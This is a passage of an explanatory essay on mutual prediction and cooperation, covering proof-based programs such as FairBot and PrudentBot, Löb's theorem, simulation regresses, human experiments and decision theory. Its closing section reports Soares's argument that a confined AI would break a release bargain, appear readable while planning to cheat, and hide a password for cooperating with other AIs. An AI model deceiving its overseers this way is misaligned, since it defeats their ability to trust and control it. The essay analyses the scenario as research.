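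The dispute matters for only some of the arguments about Newcomb's problem. In Huttegger's model of deliberation, Ruth must have a probability for her own choice, because she revises it as she thinks. The evidential calculation uses only the probability that the box is full *given* each choice, so the dispute doesn't affect it.

The regress in self-prediction can also end early. If Ruth predicts that she will order coffee, and this prediction gives her no reason to change her mind, she can stop there, because another level would give her the same answer. Two agents who predict each other can stop for the same reason if they find a pair of choices that still makes sense once both have foreseen it. The difficulty is finding such a pair without working through every level.

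### Programs that search for proofs

Computer scientists have studied this problem with programs that play a prisoner's dilemma. Ann and Bob each submit a program, which receives the other program's code and then cooperates or defects. As in Hofstadter's argument, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit it, but if Bob submits the same program with one line written differently, both programs defect.

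Looser checks of the text are less safe. The AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) discusses a tournament on the forecasting site Manifold in which many entrants wrote programs that cooperated if they found a string meaning "I will cooperate with you" in the other program. Anyone could include that string in a program that defects.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues wanted programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. Their simplest program, FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, FairBot will never cooperate with a program that defects against it.

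The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. They might both find a proof and cooperate, or both find none and defect. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question.

Let □P mean "there is a proof of P" in some fixed formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let ⊢ mean that the system proves whatever comes next. Löb's theorem is:

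If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P

In words, if the system can prove that P is true *if* P has a proof, then it can prove P.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove □P → P only for statements P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because □P → P seems only to express confidence in the system's own proofs. For example, let P be "0 = 1". If a system could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, it could prove □P → P, and by the theorem it could then prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency.

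The usual proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, then P is true." Suppose L has a proof in the system. Then the system can also prove that L has a proof, and from these two facts it can prove P. We are assuming that P is true if it has a proof, so P is true. We have now shown that if L has a proof, then P is true. That is exactly what L states, so L has a proof, and therefore P is true. The system can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so it proves P.

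Now let A be "Ann's program cooperates" and B be "Bob's program cooperates", and suppose both programs are FairBots. Barasz and colleagues, who credit the first proof to Vladimir Slepnev, show that both cooperate:

1. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. So □A → B and □B → A.
2. If there are proofs of both A and B, both programs cooperate. So (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can prove each part separately. So □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
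4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

Each program's search will therefore find a proof that the other cooperates. The argument uses only the rule that each program follows, so nobody has to run either program to know what it will do. It also works if Ann's and Bob's programs use different programming languages or different systems of proof, provided that both systems contain enough shared logic.

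Two FairBots both cooperate rather than both defect because FairBot *cooperates* when it finds a proof. Suppose Ann and Bob instead submit programs that defect if they find a proof that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperate. The same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", prove that both programs defect. Both players do worse than they would with FairBot, even though the new rule sounds more generous.

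*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates the proof and shows that a pair of FairBots is a Nash equilibrium. If Bob switches to a program that defects, FairBot finds no proof that Bob's program cooperates, so it defects too and Bob gets 1 instead of 2.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although Ann could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake. They imagine someone with a cold who would like to stay at home. The virus could be said to have "cooperated" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would go out and infect their friends to return the favour. Their second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects.

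| | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects | Against a rewritten version of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical-code program | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system for its second check. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because it finds no proof that the program cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that FairBot's proof system is consistent, and no consistent system can prove its own consistency.

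No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every possible opponent, because Bob can always write one that rewards or punishes some arbitrary feature of Ann's code. Some programs also cooperate only on the basis of complicated proofs. Any given proof-based program that defects against unconditional defectors will fail to cooperate with those that require the most complicated proofs.

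### Searches with a limit

A program that searches through every possible proof may never stop, so the mathematician Andrew Critch studied versions of FairBot that consider only proofs up to a certain length. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), he proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and speed, and used it to show that two such FairBots still cooperate if their length limits are high enough.

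This result is important because it was not clear that the circular argument would still work with a limit on proof length. A program that checks all proofs of up to a million characters would take far more than a million steps to run, so another program with the same limit could not reproduce that search within a proof. But the proof that both cooperate establishes what the search would find without reproducing it.

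Critch's theorem guarantees that a short enough proof exists, but a program that tries every string may not find it in any reasonable time. Even if each proof were a string of only 200 zeros and ones, there would be 2²⁰⁰ strings to try, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. A practical program would need some of the judgment that human mathematicians have about where to look.

### A shorter proof

The proof of Löb's theorem is hard to follow as a piece of reasoning about another person, mainly because of the self-referring sentence L. James Payor found a lemma that does the same work without it. If x is any statement, then:

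If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains this with a group of people deciding whether to cooperate. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch calls the group *trustworthy* if □x → x, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. The lemma assumes that everyone will cooperate if the group can verify that it is trustworthy.

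| Step | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | If it can verify that it will cooperate, it can verify that it is trustworthy |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | If it can verify that it is trustworthy, it will cooperate (the assumption) |
| 4 | □x → x | The group is trustworthy (from 2 and 3) |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | The group can verify this, because it has just proved it |
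| 6 | x | The group cooperates (from 3 and 5) |

The first step is valid in ordinary logic, though it looks odd. If x holds, then "if y, then x" holds for any y. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch applies the lemma to three agents who each check that the group is trustworthy before joining in. By his count, the proof takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

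*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) develops the idea with a program that cooperates if it can prove that a proof of its own cooperation would imply that the other program cooperates too. The post tracks the reasoning with a diagram of possible situations, in which each level represents one agent's picture of the other. Proving that two such programs cooperate takes two levels, compared with four for FairBot. Two levels felt right to the author, who wrote, "I imagine you imagining me, and we're done."

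*My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*, a follow-up by the same author a few months later, shows that the two programs behave identically. If the new program finds the proof it searches for, it cooperates, and there is then a proof that it cooperates. Together, these two proofs give a proof that the other program cooperates, which is what FairBot searches for. So the new rule makes cooperation easier to understand but doesn't make it happen in any more cases.

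*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) restates the rule in terms of betrayal. A player betrays you if it defects although there is a proof that you cooperate. A fair player defects if and only if it can't rule out that the other player will betray it. If Ann and Bob are both fair, they can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that Bob cooperates. A traitor has to defect, so Ann can rule out that Bob will betray her. Since she is fair, she cooperates.
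2. Ann therefore never defects when there is a proof that Bob cooperates, which means she never betrays him.
3. Bob can prove this from the fact that she is fair. He can rule out betrayal, so he cooperates.
4. Ann cooperates for the same reason.

Each player needs to know only that the other is fair and what follows from that, so neither has to work through what each thinks the other thinks, and so on.

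### Simulations that end by chance

Simulation can work too if something stops the regress. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what the other program does.

If Ann and Bob both submit this program, each simulation starts another one with probability 1 − e. Eventually one of the programs cooperates outright. The program that is simulating it copies this and cooperates, and so does every program above that one. Both players' programs therefore always cooperate. If N is the expected number of nested simulations, then N = (1 − e)(1 + N), so

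N = (1 − e)/e

For e = 0.1, this is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The regress has no fixed limit, but it ends with certainty and is usually short.

This has a small drawback for Ann. If Bob submits a program that always defects, hers will cooperate 10% of the time, and she will get nothing when it does. Bob gets 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 on average, which is still less than the 2 he would get by cooperating. A lower e makes defection less attractive, but the simulations take longer. With e = 0.01, Bob gets only 1.02 by defecting, and the expected number of nested simulations rises to 99.

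Oesterheld's program and FairBot use different methods, but *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that they cooperate when they play each other. So Ann and Bob don't have to agree on a method beforehand, whereas they would with the program that checks for identical code.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider a different arrangement, in which two artificial agents watch the same simulation of themselves before they act. A single simulation, in which the simulated agents have nothing to watch, doesn't lead the real agents to cooperate. They can tell that they are real because they have seen a simulation. They know that nobody will respond to what they do next, so they defect.

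Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on. Each time the device is about to start a simulation, there is a 1% chance that it does not start it, and the agents at that level have to act immediately. Two agents who have just watched three nested simulations might be the real agents, or they might be inside a fourth simulation that someone else is watching. However many simulations they have watched, the chance that they are real is only 1%.

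Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen the other defect. An agent who considers defecting has a 1% chance of being real and getting 3. If it is simulated, the agents who are watching will see the defection and defect in turn, so the real agent will get 1. The average is

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02

which is much worse than 2, so an agent that cares only about the real payoffs should cooperate.

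This arrangement is provably strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with the innermost simulation as the first round. Repeated games have many equilibria, some of them unfair. For example, one agent could insist on defecting while the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect permanently if the other refuses. Simulating each other makes cooperation possible, but predicting what the agents will do still requires knowing which equilibrium they expect.

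### Arguments between distant strangers

The agents discussed so far have had access to each other's code. In Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the parties are civilizations too far apart to ever send each other messages. Some writers imagine that such civilizations could still trade. Suppose ours cares about animals and another cares about beautiful paperclips. We might make some paperclips because we expect the other civilization to be kind to animals if it predicts that we will make them. Stories about this kind of trade usually have each civilization simulating the other, which leads back to the regress.

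Critch argues that the civilizations would instead use arguments about each other. An argument can refer to the other side's argument without containing a full copy, as the proofs by Löb and Payor do. He also thinks trading with one partner at a time would be inefficient, and that it would make more sense to ask what a great many civilizations could all accept. He mainly suggests a norm of respecting boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home or visiting their planet.

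A reviewer of the essay agreed that such parties would rely on abstract reasoning, and saw literal simulation mainly as a convenient toy model. But the reviewer was "very much unconvinced" that these proofs are the right model of that reasoning, because searching for proofs is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond FairBots in a prisoner's dilemma. Barasz and colleagues had already described part of the difficulty in extending them. In games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot change the problem from whether to cooperate to which outcome to cooperate on, and the proofs don't solve that problem.

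Ann's program can prove something about Bob's because it has his code, but a civilization that knows nothing about its distant trading partner can rely only on what almost any reasoner would conclude.

*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) introduces this kind of mutual prediction with a version of Schelling's New York example, in which two people have to meet in Paris tomorrow. Most people would probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. The two will be more confident in that choice if phones are down across the city and both know it, because each then knows that the other is also trying to guess the most obvious answer. If only one of them has lost a phone, that person can't tell whether the other has sent directions and expects them to be received.

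He then asks what a huge variety of civilizations would answer if each had to call something good or bad and tried to give the most common answer. He argues that they would call stealing bad. It is easy to explain why a civilization needs some stable control over resources, and hard to explain how one could flourish while praising theft. Each civilization can see that the argument against stealing is simpler, and can expect the others to see it too. Even a civilization that steals could recognize that "bad" is the most common answer.

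A simple argument serves as a focal point here, as the Eiffel Tower does for people trying to meet in Paris. The answer it supports is already more likely to be chosen, and the agents' reasoning about one another makes it more likely still. Critch acknowledges that simplicity can mislead. Suppose 10% of civilizations call something good for a simple reason, 20% call it bad for a simple reason, and 70% call it good for a reason too difficult for us to follow. We would probably guess "bad", although 80% think it is good. The method also assumes that all the parties know they are trying to give the same answer, but two civilizations that have never heard of each other have no obvious way to know this.

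### Which parts people can use

Barasz and colleagues do not apply their results to people. Their programs exchange code with perfect reliability, and even the versions with limited searches might need impossibly long calculations. They write that people's ability to read one another bears "only the slightest analogy" to what the programs do. They think governments and companies may be somewhat closer, but would not apply the theorems to them without further work either.

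Some parts of the proofs have counterparts in ordinary life. People often cooperate on condition that others will, which is FairBot's rule. They can also recognize the trustworthy groups in Critch's version, which do what they have openly agreed to do. And the argument about betrayal is simple enough for two people to talk through.

People have the most trouble reproducing the step from "we are trustworthy" to "we can verify that we are trustworthy". Programs get this step automatically, because once there is a proof, any program that uses the same rules can check it. But if Ann concludes privately that she will cooperate, Bob has learned nothing. He needs some reason to think that she has followed the argument and will act on it. Mutual competence gives him part of this, and common knowledge of what each of them accepts gives him more.

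People are also rarely certain of each step. If Ann is 90% sure of each of six independent steps, she can be only 0.9⁶ = 53% sure that they all hold. With 18 steps, this falls to 15%. Short arguments therefore matter more for people than for programs, which can chain hundreds of steps without losing certainty.

Even when a proof carries over, it may not settle what a person should do. Kovarik and colleagues point out that theorists usually treat the people who submit the programs as the players. Ann picks her program before Bob's program reads it, so her choice has an ordinary causal effect on what his program does. Lewis thought that psychological twins should defect, but he could have submitted FairBot without contradicting himself. Two people in separate cells can't show each other their code. The closest equivalent is a reputation, acquired before their arrest, for cooperating with anyone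 they expect to cooperate with them.

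## When competence is unequal or uncertain

Programs that read each other's code can check how the other reasons, but people have to guess. They may expect a partner to reason through more steps than he will, or to act on a conclusion that he will abandon when the time comes.

### How many steps people take

In the guessing game, each member of a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't be more than 100, so nobody has a good reason to guess above 66.7. If everyone sees this, the target can't be more than two-thirds of 66.7, or 44.4. The next step lowers the limit to 29.6, and after ten steps it is 1.7. If rationality is common knowledge, the only guess left is 0.

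In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) gave this task to groups of 15 to 18 students. Their average guess in the first round was about 37. Nobody guessed 0, and only 6% guessed below 10. Many guesses were close to 33 or 22, which a player reaches by starting from 50 and multiplying by two-thirds once or twice. When the same groups played again after seeing the results, their guesses fell.

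The average guess was 37, so the target was about 24.5, and a player who took two steps and guessed 22 did well. A player who took ten steps would have guessed 0.9 and lost. To win, a player has to reason roughly one step further than the others, and steps beyond that make the guess worse.

*One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared laboratory groups with thousands of readers who entered the same contest in three newspapers and magazines. The average guess was about 19 in the Financial Times, 22 in the German magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft and 25 in the Spanish newspaper Expansión. Readers had days to think and could ask their friends, which may explain why they guessed lower than students. Many readers, and many game theorists, guessed 0 because they solved the game correctly but misjudged the other players.

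Some players may guess high because they don't see how the reasoning continues, and others because they see it but doubt that anyone else does. A version with only two players helps to separate these explanations. If one player guesses 30 and the other guesses 10, the average is 20 and the target is 13.3, so 10 wins. The lower guess always wins, so 0 is the best choice whatever the other player does. Most students who have played this version still guessed higher. They can't have been allowing for a weak opponent, so at least some of the high guesses in larger groups are probably mistakes too.

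### Mistaking shared knowledge for common knowledge

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, tested a similar chain of reasoning in a game about two colleagues who arrive at work by bus ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time and goes either to the canteen or to the office. The best outcome is to meet in the canteen before 9:00. Both going to their offices is slightly worse, and the outcome is much worse if they go to different places or if anyone goes to the canteen at 9:00 or later.

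The players can reason backwards from 9:00:

1. A player who arrives at 9:00 has to go to the office.
2. A player who arrives at 8:50 knows that the colleague may be arriving at 9:00. A mismatch is so costly that the office is the better choice.
3. A player who arrives at 8:40 knows that the colleague may be arriving at 8:50, and will then go to the office. So the office is better at 8:40 too.
4. The same argument applies at 8:30, 8:20 and 8:10.

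Two players can rule out a mismatch only if both go to the office every day, even when they arrive 50 minutes early.

In the main experiment, 680 people recruited online played in pairs for up to ten rounds. Each started with $10 and lost part of it in every round, with the loss depending on how sure the player claimed to be that the colleague would make the same choice. Players who claimed to be as sure as possible lost 1 cent if both went to the canteen, 2 cents if both went to the office and $9.21 if they went to different places. Two people who always went to the office and claimed to be as sure as possible would have kept $9.80 each. The average player kept $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished ten rounds with any money left.

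Players went to the canteen about 90% of the time when they arrived at 8:40 and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50. They didn't move towards the safe strategy with experience. Two groups of unpaid Danish students, who played up to 30 rounds, lost less per round but made the same kind of mistake.

Bolander and colleagues then asked everyone what time would be safe for going to the canteen if they could agree on one beforehand. About three-quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4% gave the correct answer that no such time exists. They also asked whether a player who arrives at 8:10 has common knowledge with the colleague that both are in time, and 89% said yes. In fact, such a player has four layers of shared knowledge but not a fifth. (Some may have taken "common knowledge" in its everyday sense, as the researchers point out.)

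Still, almost everyone who arrived at 8:30 went to the canteen, so a player who understood the argument and went to the office would probably have been there alone. The office was therefore not the right choice for every player. The players' confidence is harder to defend. A player who arrives at 8:40 has an even chance of meeting a colleague who arrived at 8:50, and about half of those colleagues go to the office. The risk of a mismatch is therefore about 25%, yet players at 8:40 usually said they were very sure. A player who admitted having no idea what the colleague would do could have lost at most $1.39 in a round.

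### Tom and Dave

A partner who follows an argument to its conclusion may still not act on it. Morton illustrates this with a story adapted from the philosopher David Gauthier, who took it from David Hume. Tom and Dave are philosophy students who can't find academic jobs, so they buy neighbouring farms in Iowa. One year, Dave's crop will be ready a month before Tom's. Tom suggests that they help each other, since each harvest goes better with two people. But Dave has just accepted a job in Hawaii, so this will be his last harvest.

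Suppose help is worth $5,000 to the person who gets it and costs $2,000 to give. If Tom helps and Dave returns the favour, each gains $3,000. If Dave leaves without helping, he gains $5,000 and Tom loses $2,000. Once Dave's crop is in, he has nothing to gain by helping Tom. Tom can foresee this, so he doesn't help, and both bring in their harvests alone.

Dave would be better off if he had a reason to keep his word, and Gauthier argued that he does. On Gauthier's view, if an agent can expect to do better by making a commitment than by making none, it is rational to make it and then to honour it, even though breaking it would benefit the agent more at the time. Dave gains $3,000 from the arrangement as a whole, so he should help.

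Suppose that Tom has helped with Dave's harvest, is convinced by Gauthier's argument, and knows that Dave is too. Morton says that in Tom's place he would still lie awake the night before his own harvest. Dave might agree that helping is rational and then wonder whether this is one of the occasions when he would do better by being irrational. Under Gauthier's theory, an act can be rational even when another would benefit the agent more, so the theory gives Tom little assurance that Dave will help.

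Tom needs to know something about Dave's psychology, and Morton considers several possibilities. Dave might be able to bind himself, so that breaking his promise becomes impossible or unbearable. Or he might only be able to make his help likely. This could be enough, because on the numbers above Tom should help first if he thinks Dave is more than 40% likely to return the favour. Tom might also wrongly believe that promises bind people, in which case he will help Dave and at least one harvest will go well.

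If neither Tom nor Dave believes that people can bind themselves, they can change the payoffs. Morton suggests planting marijuana among Tom's crop and posting an anonymous letter to the FBI that will take a month to arrive. Dave then has to come back and help with the harvest so that the marijuana is gone before the letter arrives. A contract that a court will enforce also changes the payoffs, with less risk, though courts are expensive.

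Morton thinks that most human societies rely on character instead. A person gains if others believe that she keeps her word, and the easiest way to make them believe it may be to become someone who does. Thinking of herself as reliable then helps to keep her honest, because taking advantage of someone usually requires planning, and a person who sees herself that way doesn't make such plans. This would give Tom a sound basis for predicting Dave's choice, if he can tell whether Dave has this kind of character.

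### How well cooperators have to recognize each other

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier worked out how good at this people would need to be. He compares two kinds of player in a prisoner's dilemma. A conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate, and defects against everyone else. A straightforward maximizer always defects. Gauthier sets the payoff for exploiting a cooperator at 1 and the payoff for being exploited at 0. His other symbols are:

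- u′ is what each player gets if both cooperate.
- u″ is what each player gets if both defect.
- p is the probability that two conditional cooperators who meet will recognize each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that a conditional cooperator who meets a maximizer will fail to recognize him and be exploited.
- r is the proportion of conditional cooperators in the population.

Everyone can expect at least some encounters to end in mutual defection, which pays u″. A conditional cooperator does better than this when she finds another cooperator and worse when a maximizer fools her. A maximizer does better when he fools someone. Their expected payoffs are:

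- Conditional cooperator: u″ + rp(u′ − u″) − (1 − r)qu″
- Straightforward maximizer: u″ + rq(1 − u″)

The conditional cooperator does better if

p/q > (1 − u″)/(u′ − u″) + (1 − r)u″/(r(u′ − u″))

The first term on the right compares what a maximizer gains by fooling a cooperator with what two cooperators gain by finding each other. The second term covers the cooperator's losses to maximizers and grows as cooperators become rarer.

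Let u′ = 2/3, u″ = 1/3 and r = 1/2. These payoffs are the ones in Hofstadter's prisoner's dilemma divided by three. The first term is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. The second is (1/2 × 1/3)/(1/2 × 1/3) = 1. So p/q must exceed 3, which means cooperators must be more than three times as likely to find each other as to be fooled.

For example, if p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, conditional cooperators average 0.417 and maximizers average 0.367. If q rises to 0.3, the ratio of p to q falls from 6 to 2. Conditional cooperators then average 0.383 and maximizers 0.433, although the cooperators recognize each other as often as before. The required ratio also depends on how common cooperators are. It is 11 if they make up a tenth of the population, and it never falls below 2.

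Gauthier's condition specifies when an agent does better as a conditional cooperator, but it doesn't give Dave a new reason to help Tom once Dave's harvest is in. It also treats p and q as fixed, although maximizers have an incentive to learn to look like cooperators, which would raise q, and cooperators have an incentive to get better at spotting maximizers.

### Can people tell who will cooperate?

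The economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Strangers talked in groups of three for up to half an hour. Each person then went to a separate room, played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, and predicted what each of them would do. The results for 198 predictions were:

| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected | Total |
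|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to cooperate | 130 | 31 | 161 |
| Predicted to defect | 16 | 21 | 37 |

About 81% of the people others expected to cooperate did so, while 43% of those they expected to defect cooperated. The players had evidently learned something about each other from a short conversation.

The base rate makes this less impressive. Since 73.7% of the choices were cooperative, always predicting cooperation would have been almost as accurate as the players, who were right 151 times out of 198 (76.3%). They were good at picking out people who were more likely than average to defect, but cooperation was so common that this barely improved their overall score.

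Such predictions would still matter in Newcomb's problem. The players expected cooperation from 89% of those who cooperated and 60% of those who defected. If a predictor could tell one-boxers from two-boxers equally well, one-boxing would be worth $890,000 and two-boxing about $597,000 by the evidential calculation, even though the predictor would fill the box for most two-boxers.

Gauthier's condition is much harder to satisfy. If two cooperators must judge each other correctly, and their judgements are independent, p is 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.79. The players mistook 60% of defectors for cooperators, so q is 0.60. That makes p/q about 1.3, but with the payoffs used above and 73.7% cooperators, it would have to be about 2.4. People who judged strangers only this well would do better by defecting, unless they also cared about fairness, their partner or their reputation.

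Later experiments suggest what the players were noticing. *We Can See Inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) found that people could predict their partners' choices better than chance if they knew about the game before they talked, but not if they learned about it afterwards. This suggests that people detect an intention about a particular game more easily than a generally cooperative character. *Detecting the Trustworthiness of Novel Partners in Economic Exchange* (DeSteno and colleagues, 2012) compared pairs who talked face to face with pairs who typed messages. The two groups were about equally generous, but the face-to-face pairs predicted each other more accurately. Asking Dave about the harvest in person should therefore help someone predict whether he will turn up.

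### Translucent players

If people can sometimes see what others intend, a player may expect others to notice if she changes her plan. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call a player translucent if she believes that switching to a different choice might lead the other player to switch too. In their example, each of two firms can sue the other. Each firm's board discusses the decision in private, but the decision may leak, and a firm that learns it is about to be sued will sue as well. Suppose suing is worth $10,000, being sued costs $1 million, and the chance of a leak is 2%. A firm that expects the other not to sue would gain $10,000 by suing but face an expected penalty of $20,000, so it has a good reason not to sue. Because its choice can affect the other firm's, a causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning.

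Translucency makes cooperation possible, but it also makes players harder to predict. A player who thinks that others may react to a change of plan can no longer reject an option just because another has a higher payoff in every column. She can safely reject it only if its best possible payoff is lower than another option's worst. Halpern and Pass prove that repeatedly eliminating such options leaves exactly the choices consistent with common belief in rationality, when each player also believes that the others would stay rational if she switched. In Rowena and Colin's game, where ordinary common knowledge of rationality led to a single prediction, this test eliminates nothing.

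Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use the idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments. Suppose a player can pay a cost c to give her partner a benefit b. She believes that her partner will cooperate with probability β, and that if she switches from cooperating to defecting, he will notice with probability α and defect too. Her expected payoffs are:

- Cooperating: βb − c
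- Defecting: (1 − α)βb

Cooperating is better if αβb > c. This fits the finding that people cooperate more when the benefit b is larger and less when the cost c is higher.

Most of these experiments are anonymous and run on computers, so a partner can't see any sign of what a player intends. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring their expectations from everyday life into the laboratory. They cite evidence that people overestimate how easily others can read them, and that liars overestimate how easily others can tell they are lying. This may be part of the explanation, but it sometimes requires extreme beliefs. In Hofstadter's version of the dilemma, where b is 2 and c is 1, a player who thinks that 74% of people cooperate must see at least a 68% chance that a stranger will detect her change of plan in time to respond to justify cooperating.

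### When the agent can simulate the predictor

So far, neither player has been much better at predicting than the other. The predictor normally has the advantage in Newcomb's problem, but Gary Drescher proposed a puzzle, "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has it. The predictor has limited computing power but understands how the agent reasons. The agent is powerful enough to run the predictor's entire calculation before choosing.

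The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full. In either case, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor can't reproduce the agent's calculation, but it can reason that the agent will find out what is in the box and take both boxes either way. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent who couldn't simulate the predictor, and who took one box because of the predictor's record, would have got $1 million.

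The predictor succeeds through high-level prediction alone. Its advantage comes from the fact that the agent will act on what it learns.

In versions where both parties search for proofs, greater computing power does not always hurt the agent. If the agent can prove that the predictor's rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, it can also prove that the predictor will expect one-boxing if and only if the agent takes one box. It then takes one box and gets the million. But if the predictor has the stronger rules and the agent only has more time, the agent can't prove that the predictor will be right, so it takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Knowing that a predictor reasons reliably can help the agent more than being able to repeat the predictor's reasoning.

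The agent can also avoid the problem by no longer treating what it learns as settled. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) recommends choosing a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and then following it. The best policy in Drescher's puzzle is to take one box whatever the simulation shows. If the predictor can work out that the agent has this policy, it fills the box.

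They illustrate the benefit with a blackmailer who can read the code of an artificial agent that trades shares. The blackmailer can release a computer virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is very confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so the blackmailer can foresee that an agent that decides case by case will pay. An agent with a policy of refusing never receives the threat, but only because the blackmailer can recognize the policy. If he released the virus without checking, the agent would lose $150 million.

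### Splitting ten dollars with a perfect predictor

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a person plays against an agent that can simulate her completely. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The person doesn't understand the agent in detail, but she knows that it predicts very well and wants money. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, because $1 is better than nothing. So she writes 9, and the agent settles for $1. She doesn't write 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to choose a number that lets her get the $10.

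Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor does worse. The person gains because the agent can respond to her number but she *can't* respond to its number, as though she had moved first. She also predicts the agent well, because she can foresee its response to any number she writes just from knowing its aim and its ability. Her plan would fail against another person who reasons the same way, because both would write 9 and get nothing.

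The agent could refuse unequal splits by always writing 5. A person who knows this will write 5 as well, and each gets $5. But if she doesn't know and writes 9, both get nothing. The agent could soften its policy by writing 1 in response to 9 only 55% of the time, and 5 otherwise. Asking for 9 would then earn her an average of 0.55 × $9 = $4.95, slightly less than the $5 she would get by asking for half. Either policy can influence her choice only if she can foresee it, however well the agent can predict her.

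### Cooperation between very unequal agents

A less able party can sometimes predict a more able one well enough to cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its programmers, who know enough about its workings to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Suppose the programmers do whatever they expect the agent to do. With the payoffs from Hofstadter's version, the agent then averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 by cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 by defecting.

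*Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares, 2022) argues that a functional decision theorist cooperates only when doing so gets her more of what she wants. Because functional decision theorists cooperate with their psychological twins, some people have concluded more broadly that a far more capable artificial agent that followed the theory might leave something for humanity. In Soares's view, this misunderstands the theory. A functional decision theorist takes both of Newcomb's boxes if the predictor ignores how she would choose, as in the pollster example. She would also defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock would "cooperate" anyway.

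Soares imagines people who have locked up an artificial agent that wants only to make paperclips. They will release it if they expect it to give them half of the universe it can reach. Let *a* be the probability that they release it if it would keep this bargain, and *b* the probability that they release it if it would break it. The agent can expect to control this share of the universe:

- If it would keep the bargain: *a* × 1/2
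- If it would break the bargain: *b* × 1

The agent gets more paperclips by keeping the bargain only if *a* is more than twice *b*. People who don't understand the agent may study its code, decide there is an even chance that it will keep its word, and release it because an even chance of getting half seems better than nothing. But they would have made the same guess about an agent that was going to cheat them, so *a* equals *b* and the agent gets twice as many paperclips by cheating.

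The agent has an incentive to make its intentions readable, since people might refuse to release it if they can't read them. Soares replies that it has a stronger incentive to *appear* readable while planning to cheat. It could hide a password in its code and cooperate only with agents that can find it. That would let it keep its bargains with equally capable agents and break those it makes with people. He adds that people who understood such a mind well enough to verify its promises could probably build one that shared their aims, and would not need to bargain.

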